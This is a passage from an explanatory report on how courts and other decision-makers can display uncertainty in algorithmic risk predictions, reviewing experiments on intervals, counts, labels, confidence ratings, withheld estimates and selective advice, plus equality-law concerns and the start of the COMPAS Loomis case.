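Another response is abstention, where the system withholds poorly supported predictions and the judge decides without them. This affects some groups more than others. For example, 100 of 1,000 defendants might belong to a minority that is scarce in the data. If the system withholds 30% of the predictions for the minority and 5% of those for everyone else, 75 people get no prediction. Of those 75, 30 (40%) are from the minority, although it makes up only 10% of the defendants.

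Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine this problem under British law in *Unequal Uncertainty*, using loans and reoffending as examples. The Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination, which is applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. They argue that with abstention, some people get a decision informed by a model while others depend entirely on an individual official. Women and racial minorities may end up in the second group more often. An authority would have to show that abstention reduces mistakes, and that no less discriminatory method, such as recalibrating the model, would do the same.

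They prefer to show every prediction and add a yellow flag to the uncertain ones. This keeps everyone in the same process and doesn't throw information away. But they admit that flags could do harm. They worry most that a judge will override a flagged low-risk prediction and impose a strict sentence. The override might rest on facts that the model lacks, or on prejudice.

Sargeant and colleagues say that whether losing a prediction harms a defendant depends on how well the judge decides unaided. It also depends on what the court does by default. Abstention benefits the minority if the court releases people who have no usable score, but harms them if the court keeps them in jail while someone writes a report.

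Their analysis needs some adjustment for sparse data, because they measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted risk, which is the same for A and B. A system that used this measure would withhold both predictions or neither. Because entropy is highest at 50%, the system would flag a risk of 50% based on 10,000 cases but not a risk of 5% based on four cases.

A rule based on the number of similar cases would pick out B, but it could make the legal problem worse. Direct discrimination has almost no legal defence. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that an entropy threshold counts as direct discrimination, because entropy is only loosely connected to race or sex. The number of similar cases may be much more closely connected to them if race or sex helps determine who counts as similar. When Riley and colleagues' kidney injury model includes ethnicity, the average interval for Asian patients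 would exceed a 20-point limit, while the average for White patients would not.

British public bodies have to look into such effects before they adopt a system. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal held, without requiring proof of bias, that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. By the same reasoning, a court service or police force that plans to withhold poorly supported predictions should first find out who those predictions are about.

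## How can sparse data be shown, and what do readers understand?

If a court shows judges poorly supported predictions instead of withholding them, it has to choose how to mark them. A yellow flag is the simplest option, but it doesn't show how uncertain an estimate is, or why. The table applies six other options to defendants A and B, who both have an estimated risk of 30%.

| Form | Defendant A | Defendant B |
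|---|---|---|
| Interval | Risk 30% (95% interval 27–33%) | Risk 30% (95% interval 11–60%) |
| Count | Risk 30%, from 1,000 similar people, 300 with a rearrest | Risk 30%, from 10 similar people, 3 with a rearrest |
| Graph | 100 dots, all between 26% and 34% | 100 dots: 5 below 10%, 21 at 10–20%, 28 at 20–30%, 23 at 30–40%, 14 at 40–50%, 6 at 50–60%, 3 above 60% |
| Confidence rating | Risk: 30%. Confidence in this estimate: high | Risk: 30%. Confidence in this estimate: low |
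| Explanation | Risk 30% | Risk 30%. The data contain very few women in their fifties with two recent burglary convictions. Ask the probation service about similar cases. |
| Withheld prediction | Risk 30% | No estimate: too few similar cases |

Each dot in the graph is one of 100 equally likely values for the true rearrest rate among people like the defendant. The dots for B come from Beta(3,7), the distribution that gave a 23% chance that the true rate for people like her is above 40%.

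### Intervals

Some medical tools already give intervals. Riley and colleagues compare two online calculators for patients with brain injuries, CRASH and IMPACT. CRASH estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months for a hypothetical 54-year-old, with an interval of 47.7–69.3%. IMPACT gives only a single figure.

B's interval shows the judge that the data are compatible with both a low rate and a high one, but not that values near the middle are more plausible than those at the ends. In the graph, 51 of the 100 dots are between 20% and 40%, and only 9 are above 50%. A judge who focuses on "up to 60%" will think B is more dangerous than the data suggest. An interval also seems to cover all the uncertainty, although it usually covers only sampling uncertainty.

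An interval may also be based mostly on people unlike the person being assessed. Riley and colleagues explain how to calculate an interval without the original training data, by checking what happened to new patients who received a given score. But that interval describes everyone with the score, whatever their other characteristics. If a court pooled 1,000 people like A and 10 like B, all with a score of 30%, the interval would be about 27–33%. The judge would see this interval for B even though almost all the data came from people like A.

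Even when an interval is right, people may misread it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning tool on 16 nurses and ward managers. The tool showed forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences as lines with shaded bands around them, and a note explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. Participants scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at finding the days when they needed to change the schedule. But they scored only 0.38 when asked which days had the least uncertain forecast of care needs, and 0.31 when asked which had the most uncertain forecast of absences. Many looked for the highest or lowest part of the band instead of the widest or narrowest. A judge who made this mistake would think an interval of 60–66% more uncertain than one of 11–60%.

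This was a small study, and a band around a moving line is harder to read than a single interval. But *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports a related problem from a much larger experiment. Participants read an estimate of the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Some also saw the real 95% interval, while others saw a range half or twice as wide. The width did not significantly affect how uncertain they thought the number was.

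Each participant saw only one range, so they had nothing to compare it with. Judges who see intervals every day might learn which ones are wide. A judge who is new to them may notice that B's estimate has an interval without noticing that it is about eight times as wide as A's.

### Trust and worry

Organisations that publish statistics often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. In their first experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version contained only an estimate, another added a minimum and maximum, and a third added a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.5 with the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance.

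Across four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and sentences stating the uncertainty explicitly lowered it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. In a fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of an article on unemployment. Those told that the rate was between 3.7% and 4.1% trusted the figure about as much as those told only that it was 3.9%. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, got similar results for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

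Individual readers can react very differently to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies in which people read about environmental health risks. In these studies, 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The review also describes focus groups on breast cancer screening, in which a confidence interval confused less-educated women and made them trust the information less.

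A judge should trust B's estimate less than A's as a guide to the true rate, so a good signal would reduce trust in B's estimate without reducing trust in A's. The unemployment experiment gives little reason to expect signals to work this way. Compared with the original version, people trusted the number slightly more when the range was narrow or the wording mild, but no less when the range was widest and the wording strongest.

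Unemployment figures are also less personal than a risk score. Han, Klein and colleagues (2011), in *Communication of uncertainty regarding individualized cancer risk estimates*, gave adults aged 40 or over a hypothetical estimate of their risk of bowel cancer. In the first of two online experiments, with 240 people, some saw a single figure and others saw a confidence interval, either in words or as a picture. The interval made people more worried, especially when it was in words or when the reader was not optimistic by nature. It also made people pay less attention to how their risk compared with other people's. In the second experiment, with 135 people, the researchers added more text and graphics to the intervals, and words and pictures then had similar effects.

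A judge who finds B's interval worrying might detain her out of ambiguity aversion.

### Counts and frequencies

A count makes the difference between A and B easy to see. It also gives the judge the number needed to combine B's score with the probation officer's five cases. But the judge has to know how unreliable a rate from ten people is, and the word "similar" hides the fact that someone chose the reference class. An effective sample size is even easier to misunderstand, because it isn't a count of actual people.

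Researchers often recommend frequencies such as "30 out of 100 people" because many readers find percentages difficult. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested this with 50 people who had no training in diagnosing skin cancer. Each looked at 15 pictures of skin lesions, judged whether they showed cancer, saw an AI system's prediction and then gave a final answer. The researchers divided the participants into four groups:

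- One group saw only the prediction.
- Another saw the model's own confidence as a percentage, such as 82.
- A third saw a percentage corrected to match the model's actual accuracy, such as 72.
- The last group read that, in 100 samples like this one, the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

Only people in the last group were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when its confidence was higher. Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that the group had understood the information. But the sentence did not significantly reduce how often people adopted the AI's mistakes, and each group had only about a dozen people.

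The same format would not help a judge distinguish A from B. The 100 samples are imaginary, so "30 out of 100 people like this defendant" describes both estimates equally well. The counts in the table show the difference because they give the real numbers of people. Simplifying both counts to "3 in 10" would hide it.

### Graphs

B's graph shows that rates near 30% are more plausible than rates near 60%, and the judge can count the dots on each side of a threshold. B has 23 dots above a threshold of 40%, and A has none. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating the proportion of a patient's distribution above the treatment threshold to help doctors decide whether they need more information. If 40% is above the threshold and 60% below, for example, another test may be worthwhile.

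Calculating the whole distribution can also change the single risk figure reported with it. In one of Riley and colleagues' examples, a man wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. The model's equation puts his risk at 5.1%, but his distribution is lopsided and its average is 4.7%, which is below his threshold. If a court displays a graph, it should take the headline risk from the same distribution, because otherwise the graph and the figure may support different decisions.

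The main danger is that a judge mistakes the dots for people. Doctors often explain a 30% risk with a picture of 100 figures, 30 of them shaded, in which each figure represents a person. In B's graph, each dot is a possible rate for the whole group, so the 23 dots above 40% do not represent 23 dangerous women. IPDAS's *Presenting Probabilities*, a guide for people who design decision aids for patients, says such displays may be useful, but it describes the evidence on conveying uncertainty as limited and calls for more research.

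### What jurors make of risk labels

Labels such as "high risk" can change how people read a score. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* summarises a 2014 experiment by Jorge Varela and colleagues, in which 211 people called for jury duty read about a sex offender who scored either 1 or 6 on Static-99R. The researchers described the score in one of three ways.

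| Description | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Low" risk | "High" risk |
| Comparison with the typical sex offender | Three-quarters of his rate | 2.91 times his rate |
| Share of men with this score rearrested for a sexual offence within five years | 9.4% | 31.2% |

Participants rated the man with a score of 6 as clearly more dangerous than the man with a score of 1 when they were given labels, but rated the two men almost the same when they were given rearrest rates. Comparisons with the typical offender produced only a small difference. Almost 80% of those who read that the man's rate was three-quarters of the typical offender's still thought he was more likely than other offenders to reoffend. Overall, 95% of participants expected him to commit another sexual offence within five years. Many may have paid little attention to the numbers because their expectations were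 so strong.

Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, found a similar pattern in a simulated hearing on whether to confine a sex offender as a "sexually violent predator". They used four risk levels based on Static-99R. Mock jurors were more likely to vote for confinement at higher levels, but only if they saw labels instead of numbers. They seemed to reduce the four levels to two, "low" and "high".

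Labels communicate a level of risk effectively, but they don't show how uncertain it is. Suppose a court calls rates below 20% low, rates from 20% to 40% moderate and rates above 40% high. A and B both get the label "moderate". A's true rate is almost certainly moderate, but there is a 26% chance that B's is low and a 23% chance that it is high.

A label also doesn't show which population the rate came from. The 31.2% rate for a score of 6 comes from high-risk samples. The rate for the same score is 14.7% in routine samples, which the instrument's workbook recommends using for most evaluations.

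A report can combine a label with numbers. Brewer (2009) describes Oncotype DX, an American test that reports the risk of breast cancer recurring as a percentage, with a 95% interval and a label such as "low risk". The juror experiments suggest that many readers would remember mainly the label.

### Confidence ratings

If people respond more to words than to numbers, a court could also use words for the strength of the evidence. American intelligence analysts have a rule against stating how likely an event is and how confident they are in that judgement in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Following that rule, B's report would give her risk first and then, separately, "Confidence in this estimate: low".

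This form separates A from B without requiring the judge to interpret an interval. It can also reflect doubts that an interval leaves out, such as whether the data come from a different state. But the judge cannot tell from the word "low" whether the problem is a small sample, disagreement between models or a blank field. Somebody also has to set the cutoff between "low" and "moderate".

The confidence rating is also easy to misread. A judge might think low confidence means the risk is probably below 30%, when it could just as well be above. A hurried reader might mistake "low" for the level of risk.

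In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, explicit sentences about uncertainty increased people's sense of uncertainty roughly twice as much as ranges did. Calling a number "estimated" had no noticeable effect. Participants who read that the unemployment figure could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower did not differ significantly in how uncertain they thought it was. A plain statement of low confidence would probably get a judge's attention, but a scale with several levels may not communicate much more than one with two.

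### Explaining the gap or withholding the estimate

The nurses and ward managers had a more practical complaint. One asked, "What do I do with the uncertainty?" Nine of the 16 wanted more explanation of the forecasts, and one wanted to know why some days were more uncertain than others. When Rollwagen and colleagues added the uncertainty bands, decision confidence fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. One participant, however, would use the bands to schedule extra staff when forecasts of absences were very uncertain.

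The explanation in B's report names the gap in the data and suggests what to do about it. It is the only one of the six forms that directs the judge to more evidence. It does not show how large the uncertainty is, so it would work better alongside an interval or count. It would also omit gaps that the software can't detect, such as unrecorded foreign convictions. A judge might even hold B's unusual history against her.

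Explanations can also reassure people without making them check anything. In another part of the nursing study, participants saw suggested changes to a schedule, with or without reasons. When reasons were given, they spent a smaller share of their time looking at the schedule itself but accepted about as many suggestions as they did without reasons.

Withholding the estimate prevents the judge from treating B's 30% as if it were as reliable as A's. But it also hides the little that is known, including that seven of the ten people like her were not rearrested. A judge who sees "No estimate" may assume that the computer failed, or that B is too dangerous to score.

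Many clinicians would still choose this option. In a survey for *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 American clinicians who can prescribe drugs to imagine an AI agent that prescribes drugs but refers a case to them because its confidence is low. In one scenario, several drugs were defensible and the evidence didn't clearly favour one, which the researchers treat as aleatoric uncertainty. In the other, the training data rarely included patients with this profile, which is epistemic uncertainty. The clinicians chose what the screen should show them.

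| Preferred display | Several defensible drugs | Patient rare in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Only the patient's clinical data | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| Any other answer | 13.7% | 16.2% |

Both shifts were far too large to be due to chance in the 130 people whose answers the researchers could compare. About 60% of clinicians said the two scenarios called for a fundamentally different approach, while 23% would treat them the same way. The last row includes everyone who wanted a single decision marked as low confidence, which is the closest option to a yellow flag, so at most 16% chose that option for the rare patient.

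LaRocco and colleagues favour withholding the estimate in such cases because clinicians tend to defer to a recommendation even when it is wrong. But fewer than half the clinicians surveyed agreed, and some wrote that they would like both displays. The survey measured their preferences, not whether either display would help them. Most of them worked in one hospital system. No more than about 5% supported letting AI agents write new prescriptions without a clinician's approval, so some may have wanted less AI in general. They also knew from the scenario that the patient was unusual, and a judge would likewise need to know why an estimate was missing.

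The survey also asked who would be responsible if a patient had a serious drug reaction after the agent had referred the case and a clinician had agreed with it. The clinicians surveyed held that colleague slightly more responsible if the agent had reported low confidence (0.16 points more on a 0-to-5 scale). Judges may likewise expect more blame if they release someone despite a warning and that person is then rearrested. That would give them a reason to detain B unrelated to her risk.

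### Who should see the uncertainty?

Riley and colleagues want every clinical model to be able to report how uncertain its estimates are. This information helps hospitals and regulators decide whether to adopt a model, and can reveal groups for which the model works badly. Doctors need it to decide whether to look for more evidence, and to answer patients who ask them how sure they are.

But they do not think doctors should show it to patients by default. A doctor who tells a patient that 30 out of 100 similar people will die within five years is already describing uncertainty, because nobody knows whether this patient will be one of the 30. Adding a range around the 30 makes the conversation harder and may cause anxiety or reduce trust. What the range means also depends on the patient. Riley and colleagues give the example of a 0.5% risk of prostate cancer with an interval of 0.1–10%. A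 man of 85 with several other illnesses might be satisfied that his risk is low, while a healthy man of 40 might worry about the 10% and want more tests.

The patient groups they consulted put more weight on openness, and members generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. A representative of a group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival". Knowing how reliable that figure was might have changed the treatment and would have left the family better informed. The representative considered it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients about the uncertainty, but accepted that some would not want the details.

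Waiting for patients to ask about uncertainty is hard to defend when they don't know there is anything to ask about. The experiments on public statistics suggest that doctors would put trust at little risk by giving a range, although the cancer study supports the concern about anxiety. A doctor could mention that the figure is uncertain and let the patient decide whether to hear more.

A judge is more like the doctor than the patient, because the judge is deciding about somebody else. The Ewing sarcoma representative thought that doctors should certainly have this information even if patients don't, and the same reasoning applies to judges. A judge may find an interval confusing, which is a reason to test the display and offer training, but the judge's discomfort is a poor reason to leave the interval out. B's lawyer also needs the information, because the lawyer can't challenge an estimate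 for resting on ten cases without knowing that it does.

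## Do people outside the courts act on signals of uncertainty?

LaRocco and colleagues asked clinicians which display they would prefer when a patient is rare in the data, but we can't infer from their preferences how they would act on a display. A signal that an estimate is poorly supported could change what people believe, how closely they follow the estimate, or how good their decisions are, and any of these can change without the others. For example, a judge might trust B's 30% less but still follow it exactly, or ignore it and make a worse decision.

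An experiment with apartment prices shows how researchers can measure all three. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 800 people estimate prices with a model's help. Two of the apartments had odd layouts, for which the model should overestimate the price. About half the participants saw a red notice on these two, pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants said how confident they were that the model's price was correct, which measures belief. The distance between their own price and the model's measures how much they relied on it. Because the model's price should be too high, a somewhat lower one is a better answer. A court cannot judge its answer this way for a single defendant, since B's rearrest would not show that 30% was the wrong figure.

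### Strength and weight

Psychologists have a reason to doubt that people will worry enough about a small number of cases. In *Decision Under Conflict*, a report on his research, Tversky (1990) distinguishes the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight. His "weight" is close to Keynes's term but also covers how credible the evidence is. In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is strength and the writer's credibility is weight. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Tversky and Dale Griffin argued that people attend too much to strength and too little to weight.

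Suppose we know that a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but not which side. We spin it three times and get three heads. We spin another such coin 17 times and get ten heads and seven tails. Each head multiplies the odds that a coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Both coins produced three more heads than tails, so for both the odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a 77% chance.

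Three out of three is no stronger evidence than ten out of 17, although it looks more convincing. Tversky reports that in problems of this type, people overestimated the probability when the sample was small and the proportion extreme, and underestimated it when the sample was large and the proportion moderate.

The VRAG's highest category, in which nine out of nine people committed another violent act, is the kind of evidence that would be expected to make readers too confident. The proportions for A and B are the same, so readers who pay too little attention to weight will treat 300 out of 1,000 and 3 out of 10 too much alike. They may still take some account of the difference. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) found that both strength and weight affected traders' confidence and trading in laboratory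 markets.

### A warning can change the estimate

The coin problems leave people to notice the sample size for themselves. Tversky also describes a test in which researchers told some participants outright that an estimate was uncertain. The 102 participants imagined running a department in an insurance company and read that independent observers had put the chance of a defective product at 1%. About half were told that they could feel confident about this estimate, and the others that they could experience considerable uncertainty about it. Everyone then said whether their own best guess was above, below or exactly 1%. They did the same for a second case, with a stated chance of 90%.

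| Best guess | 1%, confident | 1%, uncertain | 90%, confident | 90%, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the stated figure | 46% | 80% | 42% | 26% |
| Exactly the stated figure | 15% | 6% | 23% | 12% |
| Below the stated figure | 39% | 14% | 35% | 62% |

The warning changed how reliable people thought the estimate was. It also changed their own estimates of the risk, raising them when the stated figure was low and lowering them when it was high. If judges react in the same way, a warning will make a defendant with a predicted risk of 5% look more dangerous and one with a predicted risk of 90% look less so.

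Tversky does not consider this shift necessarily unreasonable, and it resembles the adjustment developers make to raw proportions from few cases. A warning should therefore state whether the figure already includes that adjustment, so that readers don't adjust it again.

A warning can also lead people to rely on their own judgement, which they may overrate. In another experiment in Tversky's report, 55 people answered general knowledge questions and said how sure they were of each answer. They then chose between betting on their answer and entering a lottery whose chance of winning matched their stated confidence. They mostly chose the lottery when they were less than half sure, but bet on themselves when they were more than 75% sure. In a repeat of the experiment, participants who were this sure bet on themselves in 70% of choices even when the lottery's chance of winning was six percentage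 points higher. Yet people were overconfident at these high levels. Among the participants who played for money, average confidence was 60%, but only 47% of their answers were right.

Tversky's explanation is that people like to bet on their judgement where they feel competent. An experienced judge who learns that the instrument has little data on B may feel competent to decide without it, even if the judge has seen no more people like B than there are in the instrument's data.

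### Unusual cases without a warning

People sometimes rely less on a model in unfamiliar cases without being prompted to. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) compared decisions on cases that resembled an AI system's training data with decisions on cases that did not. Two of the tasks were about recidivism, and one of those used COMPAS records.

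In both recidivism tasks, people agreed with the AI less often on out-of-distribution cases. They also agreed less often with its wrong predictions on those cases, which is the kind of reduced reliance a court would want. The effect on decisions was much weaker. On in-distribution cases, people working with the AI tended to do worse than the AI alone in every task. On out-of-distribution recidivism cases, they occasionally did slightly better than the AI alone.

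Liu, Lai and Tan also found a smaller performance gap between assisted people and the AI on unfamiliar cases, but such a gap can also shrink because the AI gets worse. Their experiments compared types of case and types of explanation, so they did not measure how much a notice saying "this case is unusual" would add. People also cannot react to facts they cannot see, such as unrecorded foreign convictions.

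### Confidence ratings in national security

American intelligence analysts already give a probability and a confidence rating separately, so their readers are a natural group to study. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) tested whether national security professionals take any notice of the confidence rating. They recruited 223 military officers and civilian officials at the National War College in Washington.

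Each participant read about three proposed actions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the hostage scenario, analysts put the chance that five Americans were inside a rebel compound at either 60% or 75%. They then said three things about that figure, and Friedman and Zeckhauser varied each one at random:

- They had either little or a large amount of reliable evidence.
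- They disagreed among themselves either minimally or significantly.
- Further investigation either could or would not substantially change their assessment.

Participants used seven-point scales to rate whether decision-makers should approve the action, whether they should gather more information, whether acting would be ethically problematic, and whether it would be hard to defend in public. The probability and each of the three statements about confidence influenced at least two of these ratings. So the professionals treated confidence as information beyond the probability itself.

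They also used the statements in a fairly sensible way. The table gives the average support for gathering more information before deciding.

| | Further investigation could change the assessment | Further investigation would not change it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Analysts disagree minimally | 5.2 | 4.3 |

When more work could change the answer, participants wanted to wait, whether or not the analysts disagreed. They were most willing to act when the analysts agreed and expected to learn nothing more. This roughly matches the theory of the value of information, although under that theory disagreement alone is no reason to wait if nobody will learn anything by waiting.

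The statement about the amount of evidence is the closest to "this figure rests on ten cases". Its effect on support for action was the least certain, narrowly missing the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Its largest effect was on whether the action would seem hard to defend in public. A judge might similarly treat ten cases less as a reason to change the decision than as something to explain if the decision goes wrong.

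A confidence rating seems to have influenced at least one real decision. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Analysts were virtually certain that the reactor was military, but they couldn't find the rest of a weapons programme, so Hayden reported "low confidence" that there was one. Hayden recalls the president saying that this made a strike very difficult to justify, and that he would not order one. But Bush also had time to wait, because analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon. We can't tell what he would have done if waiting had been dangerous.

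The survey measured stated opinions about invented cases with no correct answer. It is therefore evidence that confidence statements change how people evaluate a decision, but not that they lead to better decisions. It also provides little evidence about which way a judge would lean. Leaders in each scenario could decline to take the proposed action, and weak evidence counted against taking it, whereas a judge at a bail hearing has no such neutral option.

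In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their own confidence in the same three respects on five-point scales. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of forecasts two of the ratings differed by at least three points. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that even untrained people can separate these kinds of confidence. This is another reason not to reduce confidence to a single word. "Low", for example, leaves out whether further inquiry might settle the matter, which the professionals at the War College took into account.

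### Uncertainty shown in a chatbot's answers

When people can check estimates themselves, a good signal of uncertainty should lead them to check the ones that most need checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this by giving 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, had written in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

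A control group saw only the answers. A second group also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third group saw the answer as a diagram of claims and arguments, with a score for each step. The last group saw the words shaded in red, darker where the model was less certain.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Opened a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
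| Nothing | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 66% | No clear change | No clear change | 62% |
| Each step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | No clear change | No clear change | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed how confident people were in the model, but the score for the whole answer and the scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers.

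Shading uncertain words led people to agree with the model more often, both when it was wrong (57% of answers, compared with 52% in the control group) and when it was right (89%, compared with 83%). The scores for each step led people to open fewer links and make fewer searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram made people feel able to judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere.

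Checking less can be reasonable, however. People who saw the step-by-step scores searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers, about the control group's overall rate, but for only 16% of the right ones. On this measure, they saved effort mostly where the model was right. But none of the displays significantly changed how often people answered correctly.

Poor scores may be part of the reason. The researchers chose the answers without regard to how good the scores were, and language models often report high confidence in wrong answers. People lose nothing by ignoring a bad score. Checking did not guarantee success either, since one participant who reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right, which is what guessing would achieve on questions with two possible answers. The displays also differed in more than their level of detail, because the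 researchers calculated and drew the scores differently for each. The lesson for courts is therefore limited. A more detailed display of uncertainty can make people check less, so a court should measure how much judges check as well as asking whether they find the display clear.

### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

A system can decide when to show a prediction, rather than leaving people to decide when to distrust it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this approach on pretrial risk assessment. Their 1,096 participants were lay people recruited online. Each participant read descriptions of 50 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each defendant was to violate the terms of release.

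The participant always gave an estimate first. A second program then used information about the defendant, the participant's estimate and the risk algorithm's estimate to predict which estimate would be more accurate. It showed the algorithm's estimate only if it predicted that one would be more accurate, and the participant could then revise their own. The researchers had trained this program on 6,250 estimates by earlier participants.

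They scored each final estimate as 1 minus the squared error, so an estimate of 30% scored 0.91 if the defendant complied and 0.51 if not.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | Adopted it exactly when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

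People gave the algorithm's advice far more weight when they saw it less often, even when its timing was random. But random timing gave worse results than constant advice, so selective advice helped because it was shown at the right moments. Its gain over constant advice was small, at 0.011 points. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, higher than people with selective advice on this measure. The last row of the table is an upper limit that no real system could reach, because it would have to know the outcome in advance.

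Whether the decisions were also better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If we count every estimate above 30% as "high risk", selective advice reduced the share of compliant defendants wrongly labelled high-risk from 38% to 23%, compared with constant advice, but increased the share of violations that people missed from 42% to 51%. About a third of the defendants violated their terms, so selective advice led to roughly ten fewer false alarms and three more missed violations per 100 defendants. It is therefore better unless a missed violation is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

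Constant advice also made people imitate the algorithm, which never gave anyone a risk of 0%. Participants who never saw its estimates gave 0% in about one case in ten, and those guesses were more accurate than their average estimate. Participants who always saw its estimates almost stopped giving 0%, even in their first, unaided estimates, while those who received selective advice kept giving 0%.

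Noti and Chen's program withheld an estimate when it predicted that the person would do better, not when the algorithm had seen few similar cases. These criteria can lead to different decisions, because a defendant who is rare in the data may be just as hard for a person to assess. Sargeant and colleagues make the related point that an official who judges the risk of reoffending unaided has no better access to the future than the model has. The program also learned from estimates about only 500 defendants, so it would have little basis for predicting whether a person or the algorithm would do better with B.

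People may respond more strongly to rarer warnings, as they did to rarer advice. If a court flags one prediction in twenty, judges may notice the flag, but they could start to overlook a warning that appears on every report. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment varied how often people saw advice, not warnings.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Professionals with a detailed file may not need a warning if they give the score little weight anyway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant field experiment covering 19,545 real applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle.

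The researchers built two models to predict who would be admitted. Both used the same method and facts about applicants, but one was trained on one year of past applications and the other on two. They were about equally accurate. Each model gave applicants a score from 1 to 10, based on the decile of its prediction. The two scores differed for 73.2% of applicants, a high level of predictive multiplicity. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random.

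Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, from about 4.0% to 4.4%. This difference could easily be due to chance. The effect didn't grow steadily with the gap between the scores, and there was no clear effect among applicants whom at least one model scored 9 or 10.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which model supplied the score. That is fair in absolute terms, since the data rule out an average effect much above one percentage point. But with so few places, a one-point effect would be large, raising a 4% chance of admission by a quarter, and the experiment can't exclude it.

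The officers saw one score and no signal of uncertainty, such as a warning that an equally good model might disagree. They did not know which model had produced the score. The experiment therefore measures only their reliance on the score and cannot show whether they would have acted on a warning. It also cannot show whether they decided well, because the models predicted the university's own decisions and admissions have no agreed right answer.

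Lee and colleagues offer two explanations that their data cannot separate. The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have relied on it in general but discounted small differences. If professionals barely use a score, a warning that it rests on sparse data will change little. If they do use it but already allow for some imprecision, they may be mildly and equally wary of A's well-supported score and B's poorly supported one, and a case-specific signal would let them distinguish the two. The university had also told officers to treat the score as a rough guide for directing their attention, and never used it as a cut-off. A score that comes with a recommendation might have had more influence.

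Lee and colleagues also review studies that disagree on whether people can spot weak predictions themselves. In a 2020 study of a child welfare hotline, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the screen showed a wrong risk score, even though overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. But in a 2024 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

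## What are courts told about uncertainty today?

Researchers designed most of the signals in those experiments. Real court reports contain much less information about uncertainty. The COMPAS report in the best-known American case gave scores with no interval and no count of similar people, and Dutch probation reports give percentages in much the same way. In American hearings on confining sex offenders, whether an interval appears depends on the expert. The main legal responses so far are warnings and duties that apply to a whole instrument, not to a single prediction.

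### A COMPAS report

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached.

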